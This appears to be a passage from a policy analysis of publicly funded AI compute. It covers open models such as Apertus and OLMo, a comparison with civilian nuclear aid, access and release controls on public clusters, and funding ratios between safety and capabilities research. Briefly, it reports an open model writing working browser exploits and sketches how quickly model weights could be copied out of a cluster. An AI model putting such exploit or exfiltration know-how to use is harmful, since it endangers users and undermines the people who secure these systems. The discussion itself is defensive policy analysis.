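Apertus is the most ambitious example. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion tokens of text from 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent in languages other than English. They used only openly available data and removed pages whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect them, even if the owners asked after the page had been copied. They released the weights along with the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the data and intermediate versions of the model. Most "open" models come with weights but not their training data.

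OLMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, is similarly open. The institute trained its first 7-billion-parameter model twice, once on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, and once on commercial chips. The two versions performed almost identically. The public machine saved the institute money and showed that the code worked on a different make of chip, but the model would have existed without it. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation promised the institute $75 million for further open models, and Nvidia added $77 million.

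Neither family competes with the strongest commercial open models of 2026. In a controlled test that Epoch AI described in November, GLM 5.3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Apertus's developers report good results on knowledge, culture and following instructions, and in several multilingual tests it beat models whose developers release only the weights. None of those results suggests that it could attack a browser. Public money may have helped GLM too, since Z.ai is based in Beijing and the city subsidizes computing, but it is unclear whether the company received any of that subsidy.

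Anyone could also download large models before Apertus was released. Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, after a training run of about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, more than five times as many as Apertus took. Somebody looking for a model to misuse in September 2025 had better choices than Apertus. The Swiss project mainly contributed openness about the data and better coverage of neglected languages, neither of which helps much with misuse.

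The centre's engineering lessons may have spread further than the model. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) explains how the centre fixed unstable chips, slow storage and network problems, and is meant as a blueprint for other public centres. This helps more groups train models, although large companies solved most of these problems years ago.

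### How much sooner does a subsidy make a model possible?

The best measure of how much a subsidy contributes to the spread of a capability is how much earlier someone gets the capability because of it. The think tank CNAS estimated that the cost of training a model of any given ability falls about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a team that can afford only a quarter of a training run will be able to afford all of it in a year. Free computing time therefore lets that team train the model one year earlier, or two years earlier if it can afford only a sixteenth of the run.

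Apertus's 6 million chip-hours would have cost about $25 million to rent at late November 2026 prices, assuming one B200 does the work of 2.25 of the Swiss chips. Most university departments could not afford that, but a government or a wealthy criminal group could. The people who gain the most time from public compute are therefore mostly those who could not have paid for it themselves, who are also the easiest for a programme to vet.

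This reasoning is less reassuring for the gigafactories. A European group that used one to train and release a frontier model could make it available to everyone at once, including people who would otherwise have waited years for a model that capable. The harm would depend on how much more capable it was than the commercial models already available for download.

### What happened with civilian nuclear help

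The strongest historical evidence that well-meant technical help can spread dangerous capabilities comes from nuclear power. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) examines more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors appeared to raise the risk.

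Civilian nuclear aid can help a country build weapons, as it did in India. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The recipient does not need to have planned this from the start. A country may accept help because it wants electricity, then find during a later crisis that it already has most of the equipment and experts for a weapons programme.

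Other researchers have disputed how much ordinary civilian help matters. Matthew Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that countries were more likely to get the bomb if they received a narrower kind of help, such as weapon designs, weapons-grade material or the plants that produce it. Nicholas Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argued that a civilian programme makes a bomb easier to build but also discourages it politically, because foreign governments watch the country more closely and it has more to lose from sanctions that cut off its fuel and equipment.

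A government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help, so some of the recipients in Fuhrmann's data might have started weapons programmes anyway. His finding is good evidence that civilian help can contribute to proliferation, but weaker evidence about how often the help was decisive.

The comparison with AI works best for governments. A country that builds a large public cluster for science also gains engineers who can train big models, and in a crisis it could use both for military purposes or to join a race for the most capable system. The comparison works badly for a university with a few months of computing time, because the cluster's owner keeps the machine and can stop a job halfway through, whereas a reactor stays in the recipient's country after the supplier leaves.

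Supply is also different, so refusing public compute prevents less than refusing a reactor did. Few countries in the 1960s could get a reactor without foreign help, but a research group that a public cluster turns away can rent chips from a commercial company. In one respect AI is harder to contain, because anybody can copy released weights at almost no cost, whereas every nuclear weapon requires plutonium or enriched uranium.

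### The case for wider access

Supporters of public compute argue that it lets more people check what the big developers say about their models. Some safety questions are hard to study from outside a training run. For example, the Apertus team tested whether its model would memorise and repeat its training material. The team used a method called Goldfish loss, which leaves out some tokens when training on a passage, so the model is never trained to predict the whole passage. Apertus did not reproduce planted texts word for word, even when the team repeated them up to 128 times in the training data.

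A researcher with access only to a finished commercial model could not have run that experiment, because it required controlling what went into the training data and how often. The team also released synthetic data for studying data poisoning, in which someone plants material in the training data to change how a model behaves. This research could make other people's models safer.

The claim that public compute reduces concentration is much weaker at present. Epoch AI calculates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. It also expects the top laboratories' share of the global total to grow considerably within a few years. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company's spending on compute rises about fourfold a year. A public cluster of fixed size therefore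 loses about three-quarters of its relative scale every year. The gigafactories might help European companies compete, but a programme like NAIRR does not give anyone the means to challenge a leading developer.

Some of these benefits require much less compute than others. A team can learn a great deal about memorisation from a small model, but a company needs a huge one to compete with Anthropic. A funder that mainly wants scrutiny can therefore give many groups modest allocations and avoid most of the risk of frontier training.

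### Deciding who gets in and what may leave

Public clusters can limit the danger through their terms of access. CalCompute has no machine yet, so California could still write such terms before anyone applies.

User screening, which the EU plans for its gigafactories, is the simplest safeguard. Checking applicants' identities, employers and foreign ties can keep out a sanctioned company or a criminal using a false name, but not someone who steals an approved scientist's password.

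Project review looks at the proposed work instead. A reviewer might ask how large the model will be, what data it will learn from, which dangerous abilities the team will test for and whether the team plans to release the weights. Reviewing every application this closely would be slow, and would be hardest on newcomers without administrative staff. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training compute, together with other measures, to select models for closer scrutiny. The operator of Alps could examine any project asking for more than 10^24 calculations, about two weeks on 4,096 chips.

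A test based on size alone would miss the retraining of models that others have released, which takes little computing and may be more dangerous. Judging by Apertus's figures, training a 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens takes about 4.5 × 10^20 calculations. That is about nine hours' work for 64 of the Swiss chips, and less than 1/20,000 of the EU threshold. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, so small jobs may become more important. A second test should therefore look at a project's subject and require a review if the project trains on sensitive biological data, builds hacking tools or removes a model's safeguards, however little computing it needs.

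Operators also need to monitor use after approval. During the Apertus project, users on Alps sent so many requests to websites that internet providers mistook the traffic for an attack. Some of these users were only checking whether site owners had opted out of AI training. Outsiders alerted the centre, which has since updated its procedures and monitoring, Coles and colleagues write. An operator that can miss heavy traffic from well-meaning researchers could easily miss a less conspicuous job with a harmful purpose. Alps also lets users bring their own software, which is convenient for research but makes it harder for staff to know what a job does.

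Weight security matters for models that are still secret or that their owners never mean to release. A 70-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 140 gigabytes. Alps's centre has a 400-gigabit-per-second external connection, so a thief with full use of it could copy the model in about three seconds. Limiting outgoing traffic from the relevant machines to 10 megabits per second would lengthen the copying time to about 31 hours and give staff time to notice. Researchers could still bring in large datasets at full speed.

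None of this protects the public from a model that its developers deliberately publish. That requires a condition on release. A programme could let a team train and study a model freely, but require tests for dangerous abilities before the weights leave the cluster and give someone outside the team the final decision. The Apertus developers tested their models for safety before release and warned users to do more testing before deploying them, so a formal rule would have added little work for them. It would matter much more for a team that had spent a year and a large public grant on a frontier model and was reluctant to keep it private.

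## Do these bargains shift effort from capabilities to safety research?

There is no good evidence yet that combining safety rules with public money has moved effort from capabilities research, which makes AI models able to do more, to safety research, which is meant to make them less dangerous. The public sums are small compared with what developers spend, and developers and public programmes publish little about how they divide their resources. The most ambitious proposal is to redirect chips and researchers that developers already have toward safety research.

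### Money, compute and people

Money is the easiest of the three to count. CAISI's budget is about $15 million, and Britain's Alignment Project has £27 million to spend over several years. The main charitable funders of AI safety gave far more, roughly $540 million in 2025, and they plan to give almost $1.8 billion in 2026, more than half of it from one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving. These totals are rough, because some grants appear in two funders' figures and some of the money goes to policy work and training. They also leave out what developers spend on their own safety teams.

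TechSpot reports that OpenAI's research and development spending rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which published the company's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, said the Financial Times had verified them. The research and development figures include OpenAI's own safety research, so they somewhat overstate what the company spends on capabilities.

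The best figure for compute comes from Anthropic, which estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). AI-driven research took about 12 per cent. The estimate covers one week at one company, which decided for itself what counted as safety. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. For now, the estimate suggests that the starting assumption in Gan's race model, that 5 per cent of compute goes to safety, is not far off.

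The percentage also depends on whether the total includes spending on serving customers. Epoch AI estimated from news reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving customers, so research took about 60 per cent of the two combined. If that split still held in July, safety research took only 3.6 per cent of the combined total.

Researchers are the hardest to count. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and another 500 on subjects such as policy. No equally careful count of capabilities researchers exists. Headcounts are also becoming less informative as AI does more of the research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, describes a test on an open safety problem in which Anthropic's models achieved a 97 per cent performance improvement,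 while two human researchers achieved 23 per cent in a similar amount of time. If results like that become common, a safety team's output will depend more on its share of the chips than on its number of researchers.

### One ratio, and what it leaves out

The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI. Compared with OpenAI's research and development in 2025, that gives:

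$19.18 billion ÷ $100 million = 192

OpenAI spent $192 on research for every dollar that Congress would have authorised for the government's testers. Its spending had grown almost two and a half times in a year, while the authorisation would have stayed flat from 2027 to 2029.

The gap can look several times larger or smaller depending on which spending is counted. For the third quarter of 2026, Sacra puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs at $9.863 billion, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts the company's total operating expenses at $17.5 billion. The table shows both figures multiplied by four to give a yearly rate.

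| Private spending | Yearly amount | Dollars per dollar for CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research compute, 2025 | $4.1 billion | 41 |
| OpenAI's research and development, 2025 | $19.2 billion | 192 |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, late 2026 | $39.5 billion | 395 |
| Anthropic's operating expenses, late 2026 | $70 billion | 700 |

The last row is the most dramatic but the least useful, because it includes the cost of serving customers and a $2 billion quarterly charge for matching employees' charitable donations. The OpenAI figure is the fairest of the four here, since it covers research staff as well as chips and excludes those serving costs.

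Even a fair ratio is a poor guide to whether CAISI could do its job, because checking a model costs much less than building one, as the $400,000 of tokens for METR's Hugging Face inquiry suggests. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year and had earlier recommended 184 staff, which comes to about $457,000 per person with all other costs included. The Institute considers CAISI's independence and direct line to senior officials more important than its size, and wants CAISI to place staff inside the companies.

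Funding does not guarantee evaluators access to a developer's records. METR got access to OpenAI's records only with the company's consent. Anthropic plans to give its outside evaluators access similar to that of its own risk teams, and they could learn more from this than from well-funded testing without it.

The ratio is more informative for research that involves training large models. If CAISI spent the whole $100 million renting chips, it could get about 1,200 of Nvidia's B200s for a year at the late November price. That would support many useful experiments, but testing a safety technique whose flaws appear only in the largest models would still require a developer's help.

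### Paying for work that would have happened anyway

An earmark can fail by replacing money that the recipient already planned to spend. A rough calculation for Anthropic shows how easily this could happen. If research still takes 60 per cent of its computing bill and safety takes 6 per cent of that, the company's yearly spending on safety compute is:

$39.5 billion × 0.60 × 0.06 = $1.4 billion

If research now takes only 40 per cent of the bill, the estimate is still about $950 million. On the higher estimate, a $100 million public grant for safety compute would cover 26 days of Anthropic's current safety compute. The company could spend the whole grant on safety, as promised, and move $100 million of its own money from safety to capabilities research, and an auditor who tracked only the grant would find nothing wrong.

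The usual remedy is to require recipients to maintain their own safety spending. The wording of the rule matters because Anthropic's total spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year (You). A rule that only kept safety spending from falling in dollars would let its share drop from 6 per cent to 1.5 per cent in a year. A rule based on the share would be stronger, but officials would need a reliable measure of it before the grant began.

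Displacement is less of a problem for a university group that has no other way to get chips. Charities might still stop funding a testing organisation once the government started, but that would not necessarily be a loss, since they could spend the money on safety work that the government will not fund.

### When safety work improves capabilities

An earmark can also pay for research that mostly makes models more capable. Richard Ren and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) how hard this can be to notice. They combined dozens of models' results on standard ability tests into one capability score, then checked how closely it tracked the models' results on safety tests. Results on some tests of truthfulness and moral judgement had a correlation of around 0.8 with the capability score, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Results on others, such as tests of bias and of sycophancy (telling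 users what they want to hear), did not improve with capability in the same way. More capable models also knew more that could help someone build a weapon, so they were more dangerous on that measure.

A developer could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher truthfulness score as progress on safety, a practice the researchers called safetywashing.

A funder can partly correct for it by rewarding only the improvement that general ability does not explain. Suppose the previous generation of models usually scored 60 on a safety test, and models as capable as a grant recipient's new one usually score 68. If the new model scores 70, the project deserves credit for 2 points, not 10. This correction gives a little too little credit to research that improves both safety and usefulness. But companies have a commercial reason to pay for that research themselves, so public money probably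 adds more where better safety does not help sales.

The models in the 2024 study are outdated, and its exact correlations may not hold for current ones. By late 2026 the debate had moved from comparing test scores to classifying projects, because people who wanted to slow capabilities research needed a definition of it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, concede that no definition can separate capabilities research from other work accurately. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities research than let a company pass off capabilities research as something else. They also suggest ignoring projects that use little compute.

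*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) similarly counts any research that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. This makes sense for a limit on dangerous research, where a loophole could defeat the whole rule, but it would be too strict as a test for safety grants. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning might help its developer build a better model and also help an outsider catch it deceiving people. A funder could reasonably pay for that work if the developer would not have.

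### When the rest of the package is bigger

A successful earmark may still be outweighed by general computing subsidies in the same package. Canada's 2024 budget promised C$50 million for a safety institute and C$2 billion for computing. The safety share of the two together depends on g, the fraction of the computing money that ends up supporting safety research:

(50 + 2,000g) ÷ 2,050

If g is 6 per cent, matching safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in July, then 8.3 per cent of Canada's total spending supports safety. If g is 1 per cent, the share falls to 3.4 per cent. If g is below about 3.7 per cent, safety's share of Canada's total spending would be smaller than its share of Anthropic's research compute.

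Not all of the rest would go to capabilities research, because much public compute goes to science that does little to speed up frontier AI, such as hospital research on cancer scans. A constant safety share may not be enough if the safety tax is as high as in the harder cases of Jensen and colleagues' race model.

Governments could settle much of this by publishing g, but there seems to be no official figure for NAIRR or for Britain's AI Research Resource. Of the $51 million that Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI pledged to NAIRR's pilot, only OpenAI's $1 million, or 2 per cent, was for safety and related research. NAIRR's g could be much higher, since researchers could also use the other donations for safety. Britain's rules don't specify a figure either, because they give the AI Security Institute priority access but no fixed share.

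Applicants already describe their projects, so a programme's staff could, with little extra work, label each one as safety research, capabilities research or neither, and publish the chip-hours for each group every year. Mislabelling would be less of a problem than it is with companies, because universities have less to gain from disguising their work.

There is also little published evidence of what alignment grants have produced. The number of strong applications to Britain's Alignment Project suggests that a lack of funding was holding some researchers back. Counting the grantees' papers would not show whether their research made any model safer. Better evidence would be a developer adopting a grantee's method, or an outside team finding that the method still works on a much larger model.

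### Rewarding developers for changing direction

Grants to outsiders do not change what a developer's own staff work on. In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed a way to redirect that work. CAISI would consult developers and outside testers, then write guidelines on the risks of automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building better ones. The guidelines would include thresholds for unacceptable risk. If a developer crossed one of these thresholds, the government would consider offering incentives to move chips and researchers to other work. That could be serving customers and building applications, making the models safer, or helping society withstand them, for example by improving defences against cyberattacks.

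The institute does not think current evidence justifies using the plan, but it wants one ready because a frightened government might otherwise choose something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, contains a shorter version and sets conditions for any measure of this kind, including that it should have little downside if the danger never appears and should not put cautious developers at a disadvantage. The plan would also use engineers who already know the most advanced models and whom few outside grants could attract.

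CAISI's guidelines would have to settle how the move from capabilities to safety research works and how companies stay commercially viable. The institute suggests, for example, subsidising compute for developers' alignment teams. The proposal's success depends mostly on details like these, and some obvious versions would give developers bad incentives.

The reward might have to be very large to shift a company's effort to safety research. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure costs, according to Sacra, so moving chips from research to serving customers should bring in money by itself, although this ratio is an average and one more chip might earn less. Yet the company still spends heavily on research because it expects to need better models. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's stock market filing as saying that self-improving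 AI is its core business plan, and that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. A reward would have to compensate a company for the risk of losing its market, which is much more than the rent on some chips.

The reward would also have to grow as automation advanced. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of software progress:

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

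Labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubles the amount of labour, an extra chip for research produces 2^0.55, or about 1.46, times as much progress as before. A reward that was just large enough to move that chip would then be too small, so the plan would become more expensive just when it was meant to take effect.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much reallocation would slow progress. Dean and Larsen illustrate a slowdown in which capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of a company's compute. With labour unchanged, progress would slow substantially, to (20 ÷ 66)^0.45, or 58 per cent, of its former speed. Moving only a tenth of the research compute would slow progress by about 5 per cent, so a modest reward would probably delay it very little. Moving researchers as well would slow it further.

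Paying developers only after they pass a threshold also creates bad incentives. A large reward gives them a reason to reach the threshold, and to start extra risky projects beforehand so that they have more to give up, while a small one gives them a reason to hide that they have passed it. In either case, a cautious company that never began the risky research would get nothing, which conflicts with the institute's own condition against disadvantaging cautious developers.

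The government could instead pay every developer according to the share of compute it kept out of the risky research, measured against a period before the government announced the scheme. This would reward developers for being cautious from the start. It would also cost more and pay some companies for choices they had already made, so officials would be accepting some displacement to avoid rewarding dangerous research.

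Any version of these bargains needs a way to stop developers from relabelling their work. Anthropic argues that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Chips are easy to count, but it is harder to tell what they are used for. Dean and Larsen would have companies log and classify every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. Companies would also publish descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that they had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results.

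They do not think this basic version could withstand a company determined to cheat, but they argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of all the company's compute, auditors could easily confirm a fall in capabilities research from 66 to 20 per cent, but not a doubling of Anthropic's safety research, which would add only about 3.6 percentage points. A reward for a large cut in capabilities research would therefore be easier to enforce than one for a moderate increase in safety research.

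Where the resources go also matters. Applications bring in revenue that can pay for later capabilities research. Customer use can also feed back into training, which Dean and Larsen count separately. Companies already want more customers, so a public reward for serving them would mostly pay for growth the companies would have sought anyway. The money would do more good in safety research and better public defences, which have weaker commercial backing.

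Competition limits what any single company will accept. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down alone. The government could partly solve this by paying only when all the leading American developers had moved their resources, so that none would fall behind the others by accepting. Chinese developers would remain outside the arrangement. An agreement with China would need ways to check how each side used its chips without exposing its secrets, and Fist and colleagues say that barely 50 people in the world are working on that technology, even by some optimistic measures.
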